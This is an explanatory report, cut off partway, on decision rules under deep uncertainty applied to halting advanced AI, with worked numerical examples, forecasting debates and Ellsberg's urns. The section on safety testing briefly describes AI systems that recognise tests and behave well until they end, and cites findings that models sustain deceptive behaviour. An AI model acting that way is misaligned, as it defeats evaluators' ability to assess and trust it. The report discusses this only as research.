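# Robust decision rules and expected utility in deciding whether to stop AI under deep uncertainty

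## What is the choice, and what does expected utility say?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between options when the chooser does not know what each one will lead to. Under its standard rule, expected utility, the chooser gives every possible outcome of an option a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest sum. This requires a probability for every outcome, but in some large decisions nobody has probabilities that others would accept. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have developed rival rules for such cases, some using no probabilities and others using a set of probability assignments instead of a single one.

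Halting advanced AI means stopping the development or deployment of the most capable AI systems at scale, temporarily or permanently. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that some people believe AI carries a risk of catastrophe, up to human extinction. But a policy that removed the worst cases would also forgo very large gains in wealth, health and safety. People can describe these outcomes but cannot credibly give, or agree on, their probabilities. This is called deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight.

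### Options, states and utilities

A decision problem has three parts. The options are the things the chooser can do. The states are the ways the world might be, which the chooser does not control and which affect how each option turns out. An option and a state together fix an outcome, and the utilities are numbers for how good the outcomes are. Since the statistician Leonard Savage's book of 1954, decision theorists have usually set these parts out in a table. The one for halting AI can be very small:

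| | AI would go well | AI would end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +10 | −100 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

The philosopher Johanna Thoma explains in *Decision Theory* that Savage's method works only if the choice of option does not alter how likely each state is. Halting changes whether a catastrophe happens, so "a catastrophe happens" cannot serve as a state. The states can instead describe what continued development would lead to if it went ahead, because the choice to halt does not affect that.

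The zero is a convention. Adding 1,000 to every entry would not change the problem, because only differences between utilities matter. Compared with halting, a catastrophe in the table loses ten times as much as success gains.

Continuing is better if AI would go well, and halting is better if it would not, so neither option is better in both states. The economist Charles Manski (2026) concludes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that in any problem with this structure, a chooser who does not know the true state cannot simply pick the best option and can at most look for a reasonable way to choose. The rules in dispute are all proposals for what "reasonable" should mean.

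The table also omits much, including partial catastrophes, a rival developer who carries on regardless, and the loss if a halt prevents the discovery of a useful medicine. Savage called a description that includes everything relevant a "grand world" problem, but in practice people always work with a coarser version. On one view that Thoma reports, the coarser version is good enough to the extent that the person choosing has grounds to think the full version would give the same answer. Nobody has such grounds for a two-by-two table about AI. The table's numbers are illustrative, and this report uses them below to compare the rules on the same problem.

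### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

In 1921, Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty that cannot be measured. Under risk, the chooser knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table. John Maynard Keynes gave the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead as examples of the other kind of uncertainty, because he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability for them.

Ambiguity means not knowing which of several probabilities is the right one, and it comes in degrees. In what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, the chooser knows only that the probability lies within some band, say between 10% and 20%. In pure ambiguity, there is no band. A band from 1.99% to 2% is very nearly risk, and one from 1% to 99% is very nearly pure ambiguity.

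Ignorance goes deeper, since the chooser cannot even list the outcomes. Formal decision theory mostly stops short of it. As Manski puts the point, the list of states is a list of "known unknowns", and the theory assumes that the chooser does not contemplate anything missing from the list. That limit holds for expected utility and its rivals alike. If AI could cause a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, it is absent from the table whichever rule the chooser applies. (Usage varies. Some philosophers write "ignorance" for what is here pure ambiguity, and some economists use "risk" and "uncertainty" in ways that cut across all of this.)

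The running example is a case of bounded ambiguity. Suppose that the best single estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 5%, and that the evidence is consistent with any value from 0.5% to 15%, the probability range. Whether anyone could credibly estimate such numbers for AI is a separate question.

### The halting threshold

Write *p* for the probability that continuing would end in catastrophe. The expected utility of continuing is then

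(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × (−100) = 10 − 110*p*.

Halting yields 0 in both states, so its expected utility is 0 for any *p*. Continuing has an expected utility of 10 − 110*p*, so it is better than halting when *p* is below 10/110, or about 9.1%. Above this probability of catastrophe, called the halting threshold, a chooser who maximises expected utility prefers to halt. In general, with a gain *G* from success and a loss *L* from catastrophe, both measured against halting, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*).

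At the best estimate of 5%, continuing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. That is more than 0, so the expected-utility maximiser continues.

Under expected utility, whether a 5% chance of catastrophe is acceptable depends on the stakes as much as on the odds. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as success is good would put −1,000 in the table, and the threshold would fall to 10/1,010, or about 1%. That person would halt at 5% under the same rule. Expected utility has no built-in leaning towards continuing, and two people who follow it can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to halt.

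With the table's current values, though, the threshold lies inside the probability range. If the true probability is 0.5%, continuing is worth 9.45. If it is 15%, continuing is worth −6.5. A chooser who settles on 5% maximizes expected utility by continuing, but the evidence alone does not establish whether the true probability is above or below 9.1%, which makes the case a useful test.

### Why expected utility is the standard rule

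The idea of maximising expected value goes back to Pascal and Fermat's 1654 letters about gambling, where the value was money. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer replaced money with utility, partly because an extra sum is worth less to someone who is already rich. The modern case for maximising expected utility instead starts from conditions that a rational person's preferences ought to meet, and proves that anyone who meets them behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.

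John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a proof of this sort in 1944 for choices with known probabilities. Savage's 1954 result is the one that bears on AI, because he also derived the probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) treats this step as the justification for subjective probability, including the prior beliefs that Bayesian statisticians start from.

Savage's conditions, or axioms, are about preferences between options, and most of them can be stated as follows. The chooser can rank any two options, and the rankings never form a circle. A better outcome remains better whichever state it occurs in. The size of the prize does not affect which of two events the chooser would rather bet on. The chooser prefers at least one option to another. No outcome is so extreme that even the smallest chance of it overturns a firm preference, which rules out treating a catastrophe as infinitely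 bad.

The remaining axiom has attracted the most argument. Savage introduced the idea behind it with a story about a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election matters to the purchase. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage named this the sure-thing principle, and apart from the assumption of a consistent ranking, he knew of no other principle for decisions that people accept so readily. A regulator could reason the same way. If she would halt AI development on learning that a rival country was halting, and also on learning that it was not, she does not need to wait for the news.

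According to *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023), Savage kept the principle as an informal idea that motivates two of his axioms, rather than making it an axiom. Most decision theorists now use the name for just one of the two, which he labelled P2. Under P2, if two options lead to the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not influence the choice between them. Suppose we add a third state to the AI table, in which a chip shortage stops all advanced development whatever anyone decides. Continuing and halting lead to the same outcome in that state, so the chooser may ignore it, whether life after the shortage is pleasant or miserable. Most alternatives to expected utility weaken P2, in part because many people violate it in the urn experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

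Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks options as if she assigned one probability to each event and one utility to each outcome, and maximised expected utility. Given the utilities in the table, a government with such preferences acts as if the probability of catastrophe were at most 9.1% if it continues, and at least 9.1% if it halts, so it takes a view on that probability either way. The economist Milton Friedman concluded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty was not valid, since "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event."

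Sunstein thinks that this misses Knight's point. An observer could work out subjective probabilities for his two Labradors from how they behave around cars and strangers, but it does not follow that the dogs never face uncertainty. The philosopher Jon Elster had made the same objection earlier, arguing that we can always get a probability out of somebody, but that this is no reason for the person to act on it. Manski makes a more technical version of the objection. In Savage's theory, probabilities are mathematical constructs derived from a pattern of hypothetical choices, and they need not correspond to anything in the world. A planner who wants good results needs probabilities that express what she knows.

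Another difficulty is that Savage's proof assumes that, for every outcome, there is an option that produces it in every state. Thoma's example is an act that would make her very happy even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow. In the AI table, the matching option would deliver all the benefits of successful AI even in the state where AI ends in catastrophe, and the chooser would have to rank it against the real options. Decision theorists have built versions of the theory without this assumption, and Thoma notes that many of them prefer those versions for that reason.

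None of this refutes expected utility. The axioms are attractive, and anyone who rejects one has to say which and accept the consequences. But Savage's theorem is a test of whether preferences are consistent, and it does not supply the probability of catastrophe. A minister who puts that probability at 5% and continues can satisfy every axiom, and so can one who puts it at 12% and halts. If the evidence cannot settle which estimate is right, the theorem provides no further basis for choosing between them.

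### Two ways to manage without a good probability

A defender of the standard approach can try to apply expected utility without first finding a credible probability. Break-even analysis is the more modest way to do this. The analyst works out how high the unknown quantity would have to be to change the decision, then asks only whether it is above or below that point. In Sunstein's example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say how likely any figure in that range is, but the decision doesn't depend on it because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

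Expected utility favors continuing if the probability of catastrophe is below the break-even point of 9.1%, and halting if it is above. If the evidence put the probability between 0.5% and 8%, the chooser could continue without settling on an exact value. She could halt with equal confidence if the range were 10% to 30%. If the range were 0.5% to 15%, the method would give no answer, because the break-even point falls inside the range.

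Break-even analysis would work again if the stakes changed enough to move the threshold outside the probability range. If the gain stays at 10, the threshold rises above 15% when the loss from a catastrophe is less than about 57, and falls below 0.5% when the loss is more than 1,990. Between those values, which differ by a factor of about 35, the decision depends on where in the range the true probability lies. Pure ambiguity is worse because there is no range to compare with the threshold, and Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis cannot solve that case.

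The bolder attempt is to apply the principle of insufficient reason, also known as the principle of indifference. A chooser who has no grounds for thinking one state more likely than another treats them all as equally likely, then maximises expected utility as usual. The principle is associated above all with Pierre-Simon Laplace, and Keynes still relied on it in his 1921 theory of probability.

The AI table has two states, so each gets a probability of one half. Continuing is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100, or −45, and the chooser halts. But the analyst could use more than two states, since AI might go well in many ways, depending on which country leads, which firms prosper and so on. If the analyst lists eleven ways for it to go well and still counts catastrophe as one state, catastrophe gets a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%, and continuing is worth about +0.8. The chooser now continues,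 although no fact about AI has changed. A third analyst might spread the weight evenly over the probability range instead of over the states, get an average of 7.75%, and continue as well.

For Sunstein, this makes the principle essentially arbitrary, because if there is no reason to think the states equally likely, assuming that they are is no better than any other assumption. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, agrees that the principle is sensitive to how the chooser divides up the states, but argues that the objection would also rule out every plausible rival, since they all have the same defect.

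His proof starts with two states about which the chooser knows nothing, and two options. One option pays 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the other pays 1 and then 2. By symmetry they are equally good. Splitting the second state into two copies of itself changes the payoffs to (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). If splitting makes no difference, the options are still equally good. A third option that pays (2, 2, 1) has the same payoffs as (1, 2, 2) with the first and last states swapped, so by symmetry those two are equally good as well. Therefore (2, 2, 1) is exactly as good as (2, 1, 1), although it pays more in the middle state and the same in the other two.

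So a rule that ignores how the states are divided must violate some other condition that seems hard to deny. It may break the symmetry, let a third option change the ranking of two others, rank options intransitively, or fail to prefer an option that does better than another in one state and equally well in the rest. Maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, does the last of these. It ranks (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) equally because the worst payoff of each is 1.

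Gustafsson's argument weakens the case for replacing equal probabilities with another rule on this ground alone. It does not provide a way to divide up the states, and he does not claim that it does. In the AI case, the chooser therefore still has no principle for choosing between a list of two states, which leads to a halt, and a list of twelve, which leads to continuing.

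## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be credibly estimated?

The alternatives to expected utility matter only if nobody can defend a single probability of catastrophe. The break-even analysis showed that this probability need not be exact. If the threshold for halting is 9.1%, the true probability could be nine times an estimate of 1%, and expected utility would still favor continuing.

### The case against a number

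In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to guide governments. They accept that a probability for a one-off event can make sense, and they do not object to companies using one. But they think a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a probability counts as a reason only if the forecaster can show how it was derived.

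Most risk figures come from counting past cases. An insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better as a starting point because, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there are too few of them to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

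A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate the risk of a civilisation-ending asteroid without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to large ones, and can work out from physics how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Several attempts to predict when human-level AI will arrive assume that it would need about as much computation as a brain, and even a correct prediction would leave open whether people could control the system.

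That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with training and good records in predicting world events) tried to persuade one another. Their probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 were as follows.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
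| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

With the utilities of the running example, at least three quarters of the superforecasters would continue. More than half of the AI experts would also continue, but at least a quarter of them would halt.

As one commenter on the essay noted, the decision requires the probability of catastrophe if development continues, whereas even an accurate forecast of this kind includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance if development continues and no chance if it is halted, and she expects a halt with 60% probability. She should report a 4% chance of catastrophe. A minister who reads that as the risk of continuing will let development continue, even though the forecaster's own view supports a halt.

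Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why track records, which earn forecasters trust in politics, fail to do so for rare events. One forecaster always reports the true probability. Another does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her error affects only one forecast in a hundred and lowers her score very little. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule, which penalises squared errors. These figures assume that the two people forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, but nobody has a record of that length on comparable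 questions either.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting, and the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which makes it prudent to lean upwards. They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate, but set these aside because, in their view, whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. But who carries the burden of proof has no bearing on the true probability.

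Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. Another commenter objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor had left their argument for that claim to a later essay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they again decline to quantify probabilities and instead describe what they regard as the median outcome. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, and they argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."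 It is hard to read that as anything but an unquantified judgement that the probability is tolerably low.

### Multiplying the parts

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024) replies that extinction by AI looks unprecedented only when people treat it as a single event. He splits it into three parts: someone develops AI that is generally more capable than humans, the AI's aims diverge from human interests, and humanity goes extinct as a result. For the first part, forecasters can look at the narrow tasks at which AI already beats people and at past breakthroughs in AI design. For the second, they can look at cases such as a system that was trained to sort data quickly and deleted the data instead. For the third, they can look at the many species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. They can then multiply the three probabilities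 to estimate the risk of extinction.

Tokson gives no numbers for the three parts, but suppose each has a probability between 20% and 60%. Their product is then between 0.8% and 21.6%, and the halting threshold lies well inside that range. A factor of three in each part becomes a factor of 27 in the product. The running example's range of 0.5% to 15% is about as wide, spanning a factor of 30.

Precedents do little to narrow the component probabilities further. The second probability must be the chance that a superhuman AI would have the wrong aims, given that someone has built it. Misbehaviour in existing systems shows that this can happen, but not how often. The estimate also depends on how many steps the analyst divides the route to catastrophe into. Ten steps at 70% each give 2.8%, while three give 34%. The product covers only one route, so the analyst still has to add the others.

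*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest on AI forecasts, includes a calculation of this type. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the true risk was below 3%. But his inputs were uncertain by orders of magnitude, and he warned that in such cases "means are misleading". Readers commenting on the essay argued about which average is right, a choice that can determine whether to halt. If two estimates are 1% and 20%, their ordinary mean of 10.5% is a reason to halt, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) of 4.5% is a reason to continue.

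If the numbers express one person's uncertainty about the risk, expected utility requires the ordinary mean, because the value of continuing, 10 − 110*p*, is linear in *p*. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 90% has a mean of 9.9% and should halt, even though the risk is probably 1%. If the numbers are different experts' opinions, this argument does not directly apply, and which average to use remains disputed.

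Tokson also relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the probability of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. That figure is more than three times the median for AI experts in the 2022 tournament, and it falls on the other side of the threshold. He is right that such estimates have some basis. But much of his case rests on the fact that governments do not need a precise number before they regulate, which he develops into an argument for a worst-case rule.

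### Does every choice reveal a probability?

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, can still argue, as Friedman does, that a government acts on some probability whether it halts AI development or lets it continue, so it may as well choose the number deliberately.

Elster illustrated his objection with the probability that Norway will be a democracy rather than a dictatorship in the year 3000, a number he doubted anyone would even consider acting on. A Bayesian can fairly reply that almost nothing we do today depends on Norway's government a thousand years from now, whereas the decision about AI cannot wait. But urgency does not improve the evidence. An observer also cannot infer the probability from the decision itself, because a government that halts AI might put the probability of catastrophe at 12% and its utility at −100, or the probability at 2% and the utility at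 −1,000.

### What follows from not knowing

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen called for "radical agnosticism" about AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He thinks that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing foresaw what it would bring. He considers extinction a distant possibility, but he says the same of every other specific future, so he sees no reason to be impressed by it. He concludes that "we should take the plunge."

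Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Killing everyone might be just one of a hundred things the aliens could do, but that would not make the danger 1%. He argues that base rates do not help either. A hundred major inventions have failed to wipe out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but by his count a more intelligent species has replaced and wiped out its ancestor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. His own estimate of the risk from AI was 33%, and he added that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50%.

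Cowen's long list and Alexander's 50% both apply the principle of insufficient reason. Cowen divides belief among a great many futures, so each gets very little, while Alexander divides it between two possibilities, true and false. Cowen's division leads to continuing and Alexander's to halting, as with the lists of twelve states and two states. Alexander objects that the items on a long list need not be equally specific or equally likely, but the same is true of a statement and its denial. His 33% avoids this problem because he arrived at it by thinking about AI, not by assuming that he knew nothing.

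Cowen's better argument does not depend on ignorance. He thinks the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so a halt could not preserve it. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks, that delay could give China the lead, and that international cooperation is unrealistic. In the table, these claims make halting worth less than 0. If halting is worth −10, continuing is better for any probability below 20/110, or about 18%, which is above the whole probability range. But these claims are predictions about what a halt would lead to, so Cowen's agnosticism should apply to them too.

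Other writers start from the same uncertainty and recommend other policies. Bronwyn Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, so she favours insurance and ways to redress harm after it occurs. That could work for many harms, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. None of these policies follows from uncertainty alone, because each writer also relies on a view about how bad the outcomes are, what would be lost by halting AI, or who has to prove what.

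### Harms that nobody has listed

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the list of possible AI harms is incomplete, whereas the argument so far has assumed that we know what the catastrophe would be. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to measure it. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make this possible, and AI has nothing comparable. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

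Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to imagine disasters systematically. A US terrorism insurance programme already requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

In the version for AI, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate community of underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The underwriters also watch real events and revise their estimates. The agency combines the results into an updated risk estimate, publishes it with the story, and begins again with a new story. The underlying model assumes that catastrophes of each type arrive at random at some average rate, and the expected loss per year is that rate multiplied by the average damage. A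 scenario with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and damage of $50 billion would add $50 million a year to the expected loss. Each round includes some events that no one had imagined before, so the estimate covers more than history alone would.

The Atlanta exercise was mainly about estimating losses, so it is a precedent for only that half of the task. Underwriters estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe will have no more past cases to draw on than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had. If their probabilities are sound and no two scenarios can occur together, the sum of the probabilities is a minimum for the total risk, but not a maximum, because nobody knows how much risk the list of scenarios leaves out. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot eliminate deep ambiguity.

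### What a safety test can show

Testing AI systems could narrow the range of estimates, but tests are better at showing that a system can do something dangerous than that it cannot. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. This was reassuring about the models of the time, but later models might help more, as might the same models used by teams with more practice. Evaluators can also test only for hazards they think of, and open-ended testing cannot fully reveal the risks of a system that conceals its capabilities or strategically deceives people.

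An example would be a system that recognised a test and behaved well until it was over. Suppose a system that would cause a catastrophe passes a safety test with probability *q*, and a safe system always passes. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *pq*/(*pq* + 1 − *p*). If the test catches 90% of dangerous systems, *q* is 0.1, and the upper end of the probability range falls from 15% to 1.7%. The whole range is then below the 9.1% threshold, so the chooser can continue. But if dangerous systems usually recognise the test, and 80% of them pass, the upper end falls only to 12.4%. The test has to catch at least 43% of dangerous systems for a pass to bring the upper end below the threshold.

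Evaluators may not know *q*, because measuring it would require a supply of systems known to be dangerous. If they can say only that *q* lies between 0.1 and 1, a clean result widens the probability range, because the lower end drops to 0.05% while the upper end stays at 15%.

Newer evidence has not settled the probability of an AI catastrophe. Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) cites evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and an analysis in which they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Researchers can repeat and check such measurements, but experts still do not know when a model would start to deceive, or how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to its advice. Lohn expects this kind of ignorance to make up most of the uncertainty about existential risks from AI for some time.

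### Who sets the ends of the range

Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a group of concerned participants put it at 25%. He suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The first answer is called Belief. Plausibility is 100% minus the second answer, which is whatever the evidence has not ruled out. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, and its Plausibility is 4/6 because the three unseen sides might all have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance.

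A single probability does not show this gap. An expert who says 25% might have evidence worth 25% for catastrophe and 75% against it, which makes the plausibility of catastrophe 25%. Or she might have evidence worth only 0.1% for it and 0.3% against it, and be ignorant about the rest. The ratio is the same, but the plausibility is then 99.7%.

The method of combining experts' judgments matters just as much. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule, which treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If we read these results as probability ranges, the first is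 entirely above the halting threshold, the second is below it, and the third contains it. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, especially when experts conflict, and that no combination method is always best.

Anyone who sets a probability range therefore has to show how they did it. They need to fix the event, the period and the policy in advance, so that everyone estimates the risk of continuing. Carpenter and colleagues find value in keeping scenario writers independent of the people who assign the probabilities. Each end of the range also needs its own justification, because evidence of danger supports the lower end, while only evidence against catastrophe can bring down the upper end.

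A range set by the most extreme opinions would often run from almost 0% to almost 100%, which is close to pure ambiguity. Excluding the extremes means deciding whose opinions count. For the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of estimates runs from 0.25% to 12%, which includes the threshold. For the superforecasters, the middle half stops at 1%, and expected utility recommends continuing at every probability in that range, so no rival rule is needed. If they had to pick, Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have done better than domain experts in past research. But by their own argument, skill at predicting ordinary events is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, so a government that adopted the lower range would need some other reason to trust it.

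## What do worst-case and ambiguity-averse rules recommend?

A chooser whose probability range includes the halting threshold can still compare how badly each option might turn out. The oldest rule for doing this ignores probabilities. Later rules use as much of the evidence about probabilities as the chooser trusts, and most of them developed from an argument about bets on coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

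In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. The proportions in the first urn are unknown, while the second has 50 balls of each colour. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most of the people he asked were indifferent between betting on red and betting on black within each urn, but they preferred to bet on the second urn whichever colour the bet was on.

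No probability for the first urn fits these choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers to bet on red from the second urn must think the first gives red less than a 50% chance. If she also prefers to bet on black from the second urn, she must think the first gives black less than a 50% chance. But the ball must be either red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

Ellsberg's other example uses a single urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The table shows four bets and the lowest and highest possible chance of winning each.

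| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 | 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer A to B and D to C, but no single probability of black, *b*, is consistent with both choices. Preferring A to B implies that *b* is below 1/3. C wins unless the ball is black, so its chance of winning is 1 − *b*. Preferring D to C implies that 1 − *b* is below 2/3, so *b* is above 1/3. These choices also violate P2, the axiom most closely tied to the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do C and D, so the payment for yellow should not affect either choice. But raising that payment from nothing to $100 reverses the preference, because the bet with unknown odds is then the one that includes red.

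Ellsberg collected his answers informally, but later experiments have generally confirmed them for bets with prizes. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) calls such behaviour ubiquitous in the real world. But some studies find that most people prefer the unknown odds when they stand to lose money. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how people want to treat a possible catastrophe.

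Ellsberg thought it more important that many people kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict with the axioms. Savage was one of them when Ellsberg last tested him. The economist Paul Samuelson sided with the axioms, while the decision theorist Howard Raiffa tended to violate them and felt guilty about it.

The people who avoid bet B know a good deal about the urn, including that exactly a third of the balls are red, but they lack confidence in any one estimate of how many are black. Ellsberg called this ambiguity, and he thought it depended on how much information people have, how reliable it is and how well it agrees. Plentiful information can still leave ambiguity if it conflicts, as the forecasts of an AI catastrophe do.

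### From the worst outcome to the worst probability

The statistician Abraham Wald recommended a worst-case rule in 1950 for experimenters with no probability distribution to start from. The simplest form of the rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the AI table, the worst outcome of continuing is −100 and the worst outcome of halting is 0, so maximin recommends halting. It would still recommend halting if catastrophe had a one-in-a-billion chance, or if success were worth 10,000 instead of 10.

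Maximin cannot explain the choices in Ellsberg's examples. Every bet can end with $0, so a chooser who looks only at the worst outcome is indifferent among them. Ellsberg also thought that complete ignorance was rare, and that using maximin alone meant ignoring what the evidence showed about probabilities.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared in its final form in 1989, look for the worst probability instead of the worst outcome. The chooser has a set *C* of probability assignments that she considers possible. For an option *f*, she works out the expected utility under each assignment *P* in the set and keeps the lowest figure:

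*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*f*)].

She then chooses the option with the highest *V*. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. In the urn with 90 balls, it ranks the bets by their lowest chance of winning. A beats B by 1/3 to 0, and D beats C by 2/3 to 1/3, which is the pattern Ellsberg found.

In the running example, the set is the probability range. Continuing has its lowest expected utility, −6.5, at 15%, so the rule recommends halting, whereas expected utility at the best estimate of 5% recommends continuing. If the range were a single number, maxmin expected utility would be the same as ordinary expected utility. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, the worst expected utility of continuing would be −100, and the rule would be the same as maximin.

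Between these extremes, the rule recommends halting whenever the upper end of the range is above 9.1%, whatever the lower end and the best estimate are. A government that took its range from the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament would value continuing at −3.2 and halt. If it used the middle half of the superforecasters' forecasts instead, it would value continuing at 8.9.

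An observer could not tell from this decision alone whether the government used maxmin expected utility or simply believed that the risk was 15%, but a second decision could show which. Suppose the government is also considering shelters against AI systems built abroad, which it cannot stop, and the same probability range applies to a catastrophe from those systems. Compared with not building them, the shelters lose 1 if all goes well and gain 10 if there is a catastrophe, so they are worth 11*p* − 1. An expected-utility maximiser who halts AI at home because *p* is above 9.1% will also build the shelters. A government that follows maxmin expected utility halts AI at home because the probability might be 15%, but refuses the shelters because the probability might be 0.5%, which would make them worth −0.945.

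No single probability explains both decisions, just as none explains the bets on the urns. The government avoids both gambles because it does not know the odds of either. Avoiding unknown odds is different from taking precautions against catastrophe, although both lead to the same decision when the choice is between halting and continuing.

The rule's recommendation to halt also depends on the chooser knowing the value of halting. Ellsberg expected ambiguity aversion to favour familiar strategies over innovations, since people often think they know the risks of what they already do. With AI, it isn't obvious which option is familiar. Continuing extends what laboratories do now, but towards systems that nobody has built, and a global halt is also untried. If rivals or lost medical advances could bring the expected utility of halting below −6.5, maxmin expected utility would recommend continuing.

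### What the rule gives up

Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler justify their rule by deriving it from conditions on preferences. In their setting, outcomes can be lotteries with known odds, so a chooser can mix two options, for example by tossing a coin to decide between them.

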